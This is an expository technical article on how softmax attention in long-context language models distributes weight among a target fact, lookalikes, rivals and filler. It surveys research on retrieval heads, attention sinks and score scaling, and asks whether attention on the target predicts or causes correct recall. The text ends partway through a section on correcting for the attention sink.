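# Does attention on the right item predict correct recall in long-context language models?

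## The recall task and how an attention head reads from the context

In-context recall is a language model's ability to find a fact in its input and return it when asked. The input, or context, can run to many thousands of words, and models sometimes answer wrongly even when the right answer appears explicitly in it. Most language models are transformers, networks that move information around the context through a mechanism called attention. At each step of the computation, attention assigns a numerical weight to every earlier piece of text. Researchers can read these weights, and they hope the weights show whether the model has found the right fact, and perhaps why it answered as it did.

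In the recall task, a long context contains a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821." The context ends with a question about the secret code of the river and the opening words of the answer, so that the code should come next. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) tested five open models on this task in 126,473 trials. If a good share of a model's attention falls on the river sentence just before it answers, is the answer likely to be 4821? If so, did the attention cause it?

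### The task and its scoring

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gave the task its standard form. The prompt contains a JSON object, a plain-text list of key-value pairs in braces, and an instruction to extract the value for one named key. Each key and value is a UUID, a random 128-bit identifier written as a long string of digits and letters. No key occurs twice, so exactly one pair answers the question. The experiments used lists of 75, 140 or 300 pairs, with 500 examples of each length, and varied the position of the queried pair.

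Random strings such as UUIDs reduce the task to matching tokens, whereas ordinary words would bring in any sensitivity the model has to particular features of language. They also prevent the model from answering from memory. A model can name the capital of France without using the context, and its attention to the context then has little bearing on the answer. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) uses freshly generated UUIDs because newer models may have seen the original "needle in a haystack" test, which dates from 2023 and hides one sentence in a long text, during training. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) uses random five-character codes for the same purpose.

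Liu and colleagues count an answer as correct if the right value appears in the model's output. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* also requires the complete string, so an answer with a single wrong character scores zero. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, use a small dictionary of eight one-word pairs and check whether the model scores the right word above every other entry in its vocabulary.

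All of these are pass-or-fail measures. Liu adds a graded one to the river task. The experimenter feeds the correct code to the model piece by piece, reads off the probability that the model gave each piece, and adds up the logarithms. The same procedure on a short context, with nothing in it but the river sentence and the question, supplies a baseline. The difference is the loss:

$$\text{loss} = \log \frac{p_{\text{short}}}{p_{\text{long}}}$$

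where *p* is the probability of the correct value. The unit is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms. A loss of 0.69 nats means that the long context has halved the probability of the correct value; at 2.3 nats a tenth of it is left. A model can lose a good deal on this scale and still answer correctly, as long as no other value overtakes the right one.

### What else is in the context

The target pair is the pair the question is about. Papers also call it the evidence, the needle or the gold pair. The rest of the context can resemble the target pair closely or not at all, and most of the experiments depend on that difference.

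| Term | Example in the river task |
|---|---|
| Target pair | The secret code of the river is 4821. |
| Rival: gives the queried key a different value | The secret code of the river is 7350. |
| Lookalike: same format, another key | The secret code of the garden is 2916. |
| Neutral filler: adds length without resembling the target pair | Random words, random numbers, pages from an old book |

In the JSON task every other pair is a lookalike, and there are no rivals because no key repeats. Liu draws the keys of the competing statements at random from 51 nouns, so a long context usually contains both lookalikes and rivals. If two sentences give the river different codes and nothing in the prompt ranks them, even a careful human reader could not tell which is right, so "correct" just means the one the experimenter designated.

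### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A transformer operates on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The four-digit code is five tokens in the Qwen models that Liu tested and three in the Llama model, which is one reason to compare losses within a model rather than across models. Each token becomes a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. A standard layer has an attention block, which contains several attention heads that work in parallel, and a feed-forward block, which then processes each position separately.

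Both blocks add their results to the vector's existing contents. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel through which any later layer can read what an earlier layer added. In a standard transformer, only the attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another.

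Many current models depart from this design. In the Qwen3.5 models that Zeng and colleagues studied, three out of four layers use linear attention, which compresses the earlier text into a state of fixed size. The Granite 4.0 models they studied use ordinary (softmax) attention in only four of their forty layers. Only softmax layers give each earlier token an explicit share of attention, so researchers can measure how much attention the target pair received only in those layers.

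### One head, step by step

Consider one softmax head at the last position of the river prompt, where the model must produce the first token of the code. The formulas go back to Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*. Let $x_j$ be the residual stream at position $j$ as the head receives it, and let $n$ be the last position. Three learned matrices turn these long vectors into shorter ones:

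$$q_n = x_n W_Q, \qquad k_j = x_j W_K, \qquad v_j = x_j W_V$$

The query vector $q_n$ encodes what the head should match at this moment. The key vector $k_j$ is what position $j$ offers for matching, and the value vector $v_j$ is the content that position $j$ passes on. The head compares the query vector with every key vector by a dot product, which gives the attention score:

$$s_j = \frac{q_n \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

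Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in the query and key vectors. Dot products tend to grow with that number: if the entries are independent with mean zero and variance one, the product has variance $d_k$. Vaswani and colleagues divide by the square root because they suspected that very large scores would leave the softmax, the next step, with gradients too small for training. The softmax turns scores into attention weights:

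$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_{m \le n} e^{s_m}}$$

The weights are positive and sum to one, so each is a share of the head's attention. Suppose the code is a single token with a score of 5, the first token of the text scores 4, and a hundred other tokens score 0 each. The exponentials are about 148 for the code, 55 for the first token and 100 for the others combined. The code then gets 148/303, or 0.49, of the attention, the first token gets 0.18, and the other hundred get 0.33 combined.

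The head next averages the value vectors with these weights, and a fourth matrix, the output projection $W_O$, brings the result back to the size of the residual stream:

$$h = \Big( \sum_{j \le n} a_j v_j \Big) W_O$$

The model adds $h$ to the residual stream at the last position, along with the outputs of the layer's other heads. After the final layer, it multiplies the residual stream by the unembedding matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. Another softmax converts the logits into probabilities. Because the blocks only add to the stream, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) can write each logit as a sum with one term per head, one per feed-forward block and one for the original token. Even a head with nearly all its weight on 4821 therefore contributes just one of the hundreds of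 terms in each logit.

Elhage and colleagues point out that the formulas split into two separable parts. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine which positions the head reads from, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it reads there and how it writes that into the stream. Of these four matrices, only $W_Q$ and $W_K$ affect the head's attention weights, so a head could put 0.9 of its attention on the code and pass on only the fact that the token is a number. A retrieval head is one that reliably attends to the requested information and helps carry it to the output.

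A query about a river can match a token made of digits because, by the middle layers, earlier heads have copied information about neighboring tokens, including "river", into the residual stream at the digits. Among the small models that Elhage and colleagues studied, heads that look up a match in this way developed only in those with at least two attention layers, one to do the copying and one to do the lookup.

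This copying only runs forward. The sum in the softmax stops at $n$ because the model masks all later text, so a question that comes after the list cannot affect the list's vectors. When Liu and colleagues put the query both before and after the list, all their models became nearly perfect at lists of every length. GPT-3.5-Turbo (16K), a 2023 model, made no errors on lists of 300 pairs, where its accuracy at the worst position had been 45.6% with the query only at the end. This is plausibly because the target pair's vectors could now encode that the question was about that pair.

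### Two meanings of "key" and "value"

The terms "key" and "value" have different meanings in the task and in the attention head. In the task, "river" is a key and "4821" is its value, but in the head every token has both a key vector and a value vector, including the digits and the full stop. The query vector at the end of the prompt may therefore match the key vector of a token in the task's value. "Queried key" and "correct value" refer to strings in the prompt, and "key vector" and "value vector" refer to quantities inside a head.

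Attention mass on the target, written *a\**, is the sum of a head's attention weights over the tokens of the target pair, usually averaged over a few chosen heads. In the numerical example it is 0.49.

The first token received a weight of 0.18 in that example although it has nothing to do with rivers. Real models show the same pattern. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) found that Llama-2 models attend heavily to the first few tokens of a text, whatever those tokens are, and still did so when the first four were replaced with line breaks. They called these tokens attention sinks and attributed them to the softmax. Because the weights must sum to one, a head has to put weight somewhere even when no token is relevant, and the first tokens are visible from every later position. According to Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention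 Sink in Transformers*, the first token frequently draws the most attention in 98% of heads in LLaMA and other widely used models. A low *a\** can therefore mean that the weight went to a sink and not to a competing statement.

### Predicting, causing and explaining

One might make three claims about *a\**. Attention on the target predicts correct recall if answers are right more often when *a\** is high. It causes correct recall if changing only the attention changes how often answers are right. It explains an answer if the model gave that answer on that prompt because of the attention, through a traceable route from the attended tokens to the output.

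Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims about the insides of models in much the same way, using the "causal ladder" of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual, and evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on the next. Explaining a single answer requires counterfactual evidence, because it means establishing whether that answer would have been different if the attention had been different. Liu measured attention without altering it and calls the resulting evidence "predictive, not causal".

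A toy model shows how attention can predict correct recall without causing it. Suppose the model has two heads, A and B, and an earlier layer that supplies both with the queried key. When that layer works, both heads attend to 4821, and when it fails, both scatter their attention over the context. Head A's output projection raises the logit of 4821, while head B's writes into a part of the residual stream that no later component uses. Over a thousand prompts, B's attention to the correct item will be high when the model answers correctly and low when it doesn't, so it will predict errors as well as A's does. Yet deleting B changes no answers, so its attention can't be causing them. The earlier layer is a confounder because it drives both the attention and the answer, and Joshi and colleagues stress that a correlation is just as consistent with a confounder as with a cause.

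Deleting head A would lower accuracy, so A is a cause of correct recall. But even A's attention doesn't necessarily explain each answer, because on some prompts another component might have produced 4821 without A.

Zeng and colleagues report a similar result in a real model. In Qwen3.5-9B, the softmax layer where recall first becomes possible, layer 19, normally places 0.83 of its attention on the queried entry. When they switched off the linear-attention block just before it, that share fell to 0.06, but accuracy on the main prompt format stayed at 1.00. The correct value's logit lead over an alternative value did shrink, from 23.8 to 11.6. Softmax layers 23 and 27 had compensated for the missing lookup. So the attention in layer 19 was not needed for accuracy on these prompts, but attention to the entry in general may still have been needed, since the later layers presumably also found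 the value by attending to it.

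## How other items take attention away from the target pair

A head's attention weights sum to one, so the target pair can only gain weight that other tokens lose. Suppose the target is a single token with attention score $s^*$, and every other token $j$ has score $s_j$. The target's share of the head's attention is

$$a^* = \frac{e^{s^*}}{e^{s^*} + \sum_j e^{s_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j e^{-\Delta_j}}, \qquad \Delta_j = s^* - s_j$$

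Dividing top and bottom by $e^{s^*}$ gives the second form, which depends only on the margins $\Delta_j$ by which the target outscores each competitor. A longer context adds terms to the sum. A more similar competitor has a smaller margin, and its term grows exponentially as the margin shrinks.

Take a target with a score of 6, filler tokens at −6 and rivals at 5. The target's exponential is about 403.

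| Competing tokens | Sum of their exponentials | *a\** |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 filler tokens | 2.5 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 filler tokens | 25 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 filler tokens and three rivals | 448 | 0.47 |

Ten times as much filler reduces attention on the target by five points, while three rivals reduce it by more than half. It would take about 180,000 filler tokens to reduce it as much as those three rivals do. But the target in the last row still has 2.7 times the weight of any single rival, so a low *a\** doesn't by itself mean that the head gave a wrong value more weight than the right one.

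Rivals plausibly score this close to the target because their digits receive the same copied information about "river" and "secret code" as the target's digits. The key vectors should therefore differ mainly in position and in the digits themselves. A lookalike sentence about the garden lacks "river", and filler lacks both "river" and "secret code".

If the target leads all $N$ competitors by the same margin $\Delta$, it gets half the attention when $Ne^{-\Delta} = 1$, or $\Delta = \log N$. That margin is 6.9 for a thousand competitors and 13.8 for a million. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) proves more generally that the margin has to grow with the logarithm of the context length to guarantee the target a fixed share against worst-case distractors. In the worst case, all the added text competes strongly. The filler in the example competes far more weakly. The target leads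 it by a margin of 12, so it would take about 160,000 such tokens to reduce the target's share to half.

### Measured margins and the first few distractors

*THE FIRST DROP OF INK* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) measures these margins in a real model, using document question answering rather than key-value recall. The model sees a question, one passage that contains the answer, and enough distractor passages to fill the context. The easy distractors repeat a few stock phrases about green grass and blue sky. The hard ones are Wikipedia passages that a keyword search returned for the question, excluding any in which GPT-4o-mini found the answer. A hard distractor is closer to a lookalike than to a rival, because it is on topic but doesn't offer a competing answer.

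Let $p$ be the fraction of the $T_d$ distractor tokens that are hard, and let $\Delta_e$ and $\Delta_h$ be the target's average margins over easy and hard text. Then

$$a^*(p) = \frac{1}{1 + (1-p)\,a + p\,b + c}, \qquad a = T_d\, e^{-\Delta_e}, \quad b = T_d\, e^{-\Delta_h}$$

where $c$ is the contribution of the question and instructions. Call the denominator $D$. It rises in a straight line with $p$, with slope $b - a$, because every hard token that replaces an easy one adds the same amount. The reciprocal of a rising line is convex: its second derivative, $2(b-a)^2/D^3$, is positive. So *a\** falls steeply at first and then levels off, since a fixed addition matters less once the denominator is large.

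Gao and colleagues used 50 questions to select the 1 to 2% of heads in Llama-3.1-8B that scored the target passage highest, then used another 150 to measure how far the target outscored the distractors. It outscored easy text by about 7 to 10 and hard text by only 2 to 3. Hard text scored 5.83 higher than easy text on average, and since $e^{5.83}$ is about 340, one hard token receives roughly as much attention as 340 easy ones. When a tenth of the distractor text is hard, it receives 97% of the attention that goes to distractors.

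The derivation treats the target passage as a single token. For a passage of 125 tokens, a typical length in these experiments, $a$ and $b$ should be divided by 125, which shifts the level of the curve but doesn't change the ratio $b/a$. With this correction and constant margins of 8.5 and 2.5, the target in a context of 128,000 tokens would get 0.83 of the attention with no hard text, 0.49 with 1% hard text, 0.10 with 10% and 0.01 with 100%. However, the measured gap between the margins narrowed from 8.0 at 1% hard text to 4.1 at 90%, which makes the attention lost to the first hard text even larger relative to the loss from adding more.

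Gao and colleagues used scores rather than attention weights because the weights became too small to represent numerically at this length. They also averaged the scores over each passage. The softmax exponentiates each token's score separately, so a passage with a few high-scoring tokens could take more attention than its average suggests. The factor of 340 is therefore best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

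The accuracy curves have the predicted shape. These are the results at 128,000 tokens on Natural Questions, one of four datasets, with easy text making up the rest of the distractors:

| Model | No hard text | 1% | 10% | 100% | Share of the total fall in the first 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 55.5% | 35.0% | 29.0% | 23.0% | 82% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.0% | 85.5% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 58% |
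| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0% | 69.0% | 45.5% | 32.5% | 63% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 91.5% | 88.0% | 84.5% | 77.5% | 50% |

If every hard passage lowered accuracy by the same amount, the last column would be 10%. Each accuracy comes from 200 questions, so differences of two or three points mean little. The pattern also isn't universal. On HotpotQA, with random Wikipedia passages in place of the easy text, Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.0% with no hard distractors, 43.5% with 10% and 48.0% with 100%.

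The formula fits a filtering experiment less well. Gao and colleagues started with 131,000 tokens of mixed hard and random passages, then removed mostly hard passages in one condition and mostly random ones in the other. Accuracy rose about equally in both conditions as the context shrank to 47,000 tokens, even though hard text fell from about 105,000 tokens to 21,000 in the first and stayed at about 26,000 in the second. If hard text dominates the formula's denominator, removing random passages should barely have changed *a\**.

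One possible explanation is that random Wikipedia passages compete much more strongly for attention than the easy text used to measure the margins. Results from Qwen2.5-7B give this some support. Without hard distractors, its accuracy was 68.0% with easy text but 44.5% with random passages. The other possibility is that length lowers accuracy through something other than attention on the target.

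### Dispersion as the context grows

Even filler that scores poorly must eventually win if there is enough of it. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove this for transformers with ordinary global attention. Suppose all of a head's scores lie within a range of width $\delta$, however long the input. A token does best when it sits at the top of the range and the other $n-1$ tokens sit at the bottom, and even then

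$$a_j \le \frac{e^{\delta}}{n}$$

The rest of the proof shows that such a range always exists. A model has a finite vocabulary, so the vectors entering the first layer lie in a bounded region. Feed-forward blocks are continuous and attention takes weighted averages, so their outputs stay bounded too. The scores in every layer are therefore bounded, and for any given share of a head's attention, there is a length beyond which no token can receive more than that share.

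The theorem does not fix the context length at which attention disperses. On a code file of about 4,000 tokens, Veličković and colleagues measured the range of scores in each head of Gemma 2B. The average range was 5.69, which limits any one token to about 0.07 of the attention at that length. But the widest head had a range of 14.78, so the bound has no effect on it until the context reaches about 2.6 million tokens. The heads that do recall are presumably among the sharper ones, so for them the guaranteed dispersion may begin only at contexts longer than those in everyday use.

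The same paper also shows dispersion directly in a toy model with one attention head, trained to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. The model was right 98.6% of the time with 16 items, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384, and its attention weights spread out as the sets grew. The items came from the same distribution at every size, so larger sets also held more items close to the maximum, and the decline reflects this closer competition as well as the greater length.

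Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition*, come closer to isolating length. They kept one supporting fact fixed, added up to 4,000 tokens of background text, and measured attention in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. As the number of other tokens rose about 110-fold, attention mass on the fact, averaged over all heads, fell to 0.435 of its initial value. It would have fallen far more if all tokens had scored equally, so most of the added text must have scored low.

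In Llama-3-8B, the chance that a given background token scored at least as high as a token of the fact dropped from 0.44 to 0.17 as the background grew. But there were so many more background tokens that, across the four models, the number ranked above the fact still rose 50-fold on average.

The loss can be much greater when the added text consists of more candidates. Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, trained a small Qwen3 model to name the one relevant document in its context. They trained it on 256 documents at a time and tested it on up to 10,000, or about a million tokens. Many of the documents were chosen because they were hard to tell from a right answer. As the collection grew, the relevant document's share of the attention output in layer 19 fell from 0.91 to 0.01. The size of the output barely changed, but nearly all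 of it now came from other documents. On the MS MARCO dataset, the model named the right document 95.8% of the time in the smallest collection and 0.2% in the largest.

### The highest of many competitors

The formulas so far give each kind of competitor a typical score, but real scores vary, and a longer context makes an unusually high one more likely. In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026) build a theory on the highest competitor score. They assume that the $N$ competitors' scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, and that the target's score never exceeds $\gamma$. They also assume that when *a\** is below some threshold $\rho$, the model does no better than a base accuracy $A_0$.

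A single competitor can push *a\** below $\rho$ by scoring $\log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$ above the target. The chance that one draw stays under that level is a fixed number below one, and the chance that all $N$ do is its $N$th power. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, this gives an upper limit on accuracy:

$$A_N \le A_0 + (1-A_0)\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{\gamma + \log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}{\sigma}\right)\right]^N$$

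For a fixed $\gamma$, the limit falls towards $A_0$ as the number of competitors $N$ grows. To prevent this, the target's score has to rise roughly as $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$. That is $3.0\sigma$ for 100 competitors, $3.7\sigma$ for a thousand and $5.3\sigma$ for a million.

This grows more slowly than $\log N$, but outscoring the top competitor is necessary, not sufficient, because the lower-scoring competitors together also take attention. With σ = 1 and a thousand competitors, the exponentials of their scores add up to about 1,650. The target then needs a score of 7.4 to keep half of the attention, about twice what it needs to beat the top competitor.

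Ghaffari and colleagues tested the theory's accuracy curve on GPT-4o without access to its attention. They hid a fact in 100 to 1,000 sentences, along with several decoys that gave other values in the same phrasing. The model was right in 10 of 10 trials with 100 sentences and 8 of 10 at each of three greater lengths. The fitted curve puts the base accuracy at 0.78, well above what guessing among several values would give. However, a curve with two free parameters can fit four points for many reasons. Every wrong answer was one of the decoy values, but the experiment provides little evidence about extreme scores.

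In Llama-3-8B, the highest log attention weight on a distractor sentence, measured in standard deviations, was 93 to 97% of the predicted $\sqrt{2\log N}$ for N = 20, 50 and 100 distractors. In Gemma-3-4B, it was close to the prediction at 20 and 100 distractors but far above it at 50. The log weights weren't normally distributed in Gemma, and in both models they weren't independent at 100 distractors. The measurements support the predicted growth of the maximum, but they don't show that a high maximum leads to a wrong answer, since Gemma answered all 30 of its trials correctly.

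Gemma made errors when Ghaffari and colleagues replaced some of its 50 filler sentences with exact rivals, which differed from the target sentence only in the number. Accuracy over 15 trials fell from 1.00 with no rivals to 0.67 with one, 0.33 with two and 0.07 with five. Guessing evenly among the candidates would give 0.50 with one rival, 0.33 with two and 0.17 with five. Dividing attention equally among these sentences would produce the same pattern, but so would any other mechanism, because nothing in the prompt marks any number as correct.

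### Scaling the scores with length

If the margin a target needs grows with length, a model could multiply all its scores by a factor that grows too. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, builds this into the softmax:

$$a_j = \frac{e^{(r \log n)\, s_j}}{\sum_m e^{(r \log n)\, s_m}} = \frac{n^{\,r s_j}}{\sum_m n^{\,r s_m}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the context, and each head learns its own constant $r$. A competitor that scores $\Delta$ below the target now adds $n^{-r\Delta}$ to the denominator, relative to the target's own term. About $n$ such competitors together add $n^{1-r\Delta}$, which shrinks with length if $\Delta > 1/r$, so a fixed margin is enough at any length. Nakanishi chose the logarithm after training a model that could learn a separate factor for each context length and finding that the learned factors closely followed a logarithmic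 curve.

Nakanishi then trained models of 162 million parameters on sequences of 1,024 tokens and measured their attention to a seven-digit number hidden in 8,000 tokens. The top heads attended strongly to the number with Scalable-Softmax, but with ordinary softmax even the head that attended to it most gave it almost no weight. Recall with Scalable-Softmax remained fairly accurate at about ten times the training length.

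Dilution may not account for the whole difference. Before testing, Nakanishi also changed RoPE, the scheme that encodes token positions in the query and key vectors, by multiplying one of its constants by 50. That change made the ordinary model worse even on short contexts, so some of the other model's advantage could come from tolerating altered position codes better.

*Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026) separates the effect of scaling that grows with length from the effect of sharper attention in general, although it reports only recall, not attention. Its model, HypeNet, performed poorly on contexts longer than those it was trained on when its attention scores were not scaled. Multiplying the scores by 1.5 at every position helped, and a factor that grew logarithmically with length helped more. Gollapudi and colleagues combined logarithmic scaling with a rule that limits which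 documents take part in attention. This raised accuracy at a million tokens from 0.2% to 20.0%, about the same as a conventional search model built on the same base model.

Theorists disagree about how fast the factor should grow. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, find that the critical rate in a simplified transformer is $\log n$. If the factor grows more slowly, all the tokens' vectors collapse to a single direction, and if it grows faster, attention stops moving information between tokens. They argue that this justifies the scaling used in Qwen models and in YaRN, a method for extending a model's context. Other analyses find rates of $\sqrt{\log n}$ or $(\log n)^2$.

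*A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) traces the disagreement to different assumptions about how many competitors have scores close to the top score. The factor must grow as $\log n$ if all of them are a fixed distance below the top score, but $\sqrt{\log n}$ is enough if the scores are normally distributed, because the gap between the top score and most of the others then widens as $n$ grows.

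Scaling raises the target's share of attention much more against filler than against rivals. For models that switch to Scalable-Softmax after training, Nakanishi sets $r$ to 0.168, which keeps the average factor over the training lengths at about one. (In Gao and colleagues' tests, sharpening a trained model's attention lowered accuracy.) At 10,000 tokens the factor is 1.55. In the worked example, that raises the target's share against 10,000 filler tokens from 0.94 to more than 0.999, but only from 0.46 to 0.61 when three rivals are also present. If a single rival outscores the target by one point, scaling lowers the target's share against that rival from 0.27 to 0.18.

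## How attention on the target pair is measured

The calculations so far followed one head at one position. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, and each has its own attention weights at every position in the prompt. To reduce these to a single number, a researcher has to choose a set of heads $H$, a set of positions $Q$ from which to read the attention, and a set of target tokens $T$. If $a^h_{ij}$ is the weight that head $h$ gives token $j$ when it reads from position $i$, then

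$$a^* = \frac{1}{|H|\,|Q|} \sum_{h \in H} \sum_{i \in Q} \sum_{j \in T} a^h_{ij}$$

Liu selects the eight heads that attend most to the target sentence in the short context, then measures their attention from the last token of the prompt to every token of the target sentence. Other researchers measure attention differently, and one method can miss a failure that is obvious with another.

### Why the choice of heads matters

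In an invented example, a model has four heads. Heads A and B look up the queried key, while C and D attend to whatever comes just before the question. In one prompt, the river sentence is in the middle of the list, A and B attend to it, and the model answers 4821. In another, the river sentence is last, so C and D attend to it, but A and B attend to an earlier rival and the model answers 7350.

| Attention on the target | A | B | C | D | Average of all four | Average of A and B |
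|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.375 | 0.70 |
| Wrong answer | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.375 | 0.10 |

The all-head average is the same in both cases because C and D happen to attend to the target when the model fails. In a real model, the average could barely change when the model fails, even without this coincidence. If attention on the target fell from 0.70 to 0.10 in eight of 1,024 heads and didn't change in the rest, the all-head average would fall by less than 0.005.

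### Choosing heads by what they copy

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, which they first posted in 2024, introduced the term "retrieval head" and a score for finding such heads:

1. Hide a target sentence in unrelated text, ask about it, and let the model write its answer.
2. For each token the model writes, find the context token to which the head gives its largest weight.
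3. Count a copy if that context token lies in the target sentence and is identical to the token the model writes.

The head's score is the fraction of the target sentence that it copies:

$$\text{copy score}_h = \frac{|g_h|}{|k|}$$

where $k$ is the set of tokens in the target sentence and $g_h$ is the set of those that head $h$ copied. A head that copies nine tokens out of ten scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, with three target sentences, 20 context lengths from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and ten positions in the text. They counted any head with an average above 0.1 as a retrieval head.

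Across the tested models, only 3 to 6% of heads scored above 0.1 and fewer than 1% scored above 0.5, while 45 to 73% never copied anything. Fine-tuning a model barely changed which heads were retrieval heads. The usual figure of under 5% retrieval heads depends on the threshold and the scoring rule. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* uses the same 0.1 threshold but only checks whether a head's largest attention weight falls on the target just before the answer. By that rule, the share ranges from 4.1% in LLaMA-2-7B to 8.5% in OLMo-2-7B.

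The copy score is for choosing heads and can't replace *a\** on individual prompts. If the model answers 7350 instead of 4821, every head scores zero on that prompt, even one with 0.9 of its attention on 4821. The score also doesn't depend on how large the largest weight is. A head with 0.2 of its attention on the right token gets full credit if no other token has more, while a head with 0.4 on the right token and 0.5 on the attention sink gets none.

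### Choosing heads by attention mass

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, dropped the requirement that the head copy anything. Their score for a head, the QRscore, is its attention from the question to the relevant passage:

$$\text{QRscore}_h = \frac{1}{|q|} \sum_{i \in q} \sum_{j \in T} a^h_{ij}$$

where $q$ is the set of question tokens and $T$ the tokens of the relevant passage or passages. This is *a\** for a single head, read from the whole question. Zhang and colleagues averaged it over about a hundred realistic questions and kept the 16 highest-scoring heads in models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. They call these heads QRHeads. The method needs a label for the relevant passage but no answer from the model, so it can also find heads that help the model paraphrase or reason.

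They compared sets of heads by ranking the parts of a long chat history according to the attention each part received, then checking how many of the relevant parts ranked near the top. With Llama-3.1-8B, recall was 59.8% with 16 random heads, 73.2% with all heads, 81.5% with heads chosen by the copy score and 85.6% with QRHeads. When they chose heads by applying the QRscore to Wu and colleagues' artificial test, recall was 83.4%, so about half of the gain over the copy score came from the scoring rule and the rest from the more realistic questions. Recall here measures how well attention locates the relevant text and doesn't depend on the model's answers.

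Different rules select noticeably different heads:

| Model | Rules compared | Share of each list in common |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Largest weight before the answer; attention to the target while writing the answer | 36% |
| OLMo-2-7B | Same as for Qwen2.5-7B | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, top 32 heads | Copy score; QRscore | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, top 64 heads | Copy score; QRscore | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, top 64 heads | QRscore on separate sets of questions | 80–83% |

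*Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* reports the Qwen and OLMo figures as 22% and 47% of the two lists combined, and the Llama figures come from Zhang and colleagues. The QRscore selects mostly the same heads when the questions change, so sampling noise can't explain most of its disagreement with the copy score. Which heads count as a model's retrieval heads therefore depends on the detection method, and two papers that report attention in retrieval heads may be measuring largely different heads.

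### Which position to read from

The last token of the prompt is a natural place to measure attention because the model predicts the start of the answer there. Averaging over the question, as the QRscore does, includes positions where the lookup can't yet have happened. In "what is the secret code of the river?", the model can't identify the right code at the words before "river", because each token can attend only to itself and earlier text. *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) averages over the tokens of the model's own answer instead. This covers every step of the copying, but attention is then measured at different words for right and wrong answers.

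An answer of several tokens may involve different heads at each step. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* applies the copy test to each generated token separately. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 heads passed at a typical token, but 238 passed at least once. Of the heads that passed at either of two consecutive tokens, only about 28% passed at both. A fixed list of the top 100 heads contains nearly all the heads that pass at a typical token, but most of the list is idle at any given token, which dilutes the average. The paper argues instead that even a long list misses most of the active heads, because the overlap between the list and the active heads (as a share of both sets combined) fell from 0.35 with the top 20 heads to 0.12 with the top 100. But 13 heads can't make up more than 13% of a list of 100, so an overlap of 0.12 is close to the maximum possible.

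Liu's loss covers every token of the code, while *a\** is measured only at the position before the first token. In the Qwen models, the first of the code's five tokens is probably just a space. *a\** may still show whether the model has located the code, but it doesn't show whether the heads that copy the later digits are attending to the right place.

### Which target tokens to count

The target pair contains a key string and a value string, and attention on the value string is the more direct sign of a lookup. *The Token Before the Value Is the Key* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows this with prompts in which one word follows another, such as "Anna Oslo". When "Anna" appears again, the head attends to "Oslo", using the same kind of copied information that lets a query about a river match its digits. In Qwen3.5-4B, corrupting this information reduced the correct value's logit lead over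 a distractor by 1.44. Restoring the original key vector at the value's position in the next attention layer recovered 1.42 of that loss.

Summing attention over the whole target sentence can't distinguish a head that attends to the value, "4821", from one that attends to the key, "river". Counting only attention to the value fixes this, but the count should include all of the value's tokens. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) finds that when Llama-2-7B copies a word made of several tokens, some heads attend to the next token to be copied and others to the word's last token.

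Summing the weights gives a share of the head's attention, but longer targets get larger sums. A head that attends evenly to 1,000 tokens gives 0.012 to a sentence of 12 tokens and 0.125 to a passage of 125. Averaging over the target's tokens removes the advantage of length, but it gives a low score to a passage with one decisive token. The choice matters little in the river task, where every target sentence has about the same length, but it matters more for documents.

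### What to do about the attention sink

Liu leaves the sink in, so *a\** can change because the sink gained or lost weight. One remedy is to divide by the attention that didn't go to the sink:

$$a^*_{\text{no sink}} = \frac{a^*}{1 - a_{\text{sink}}}$$

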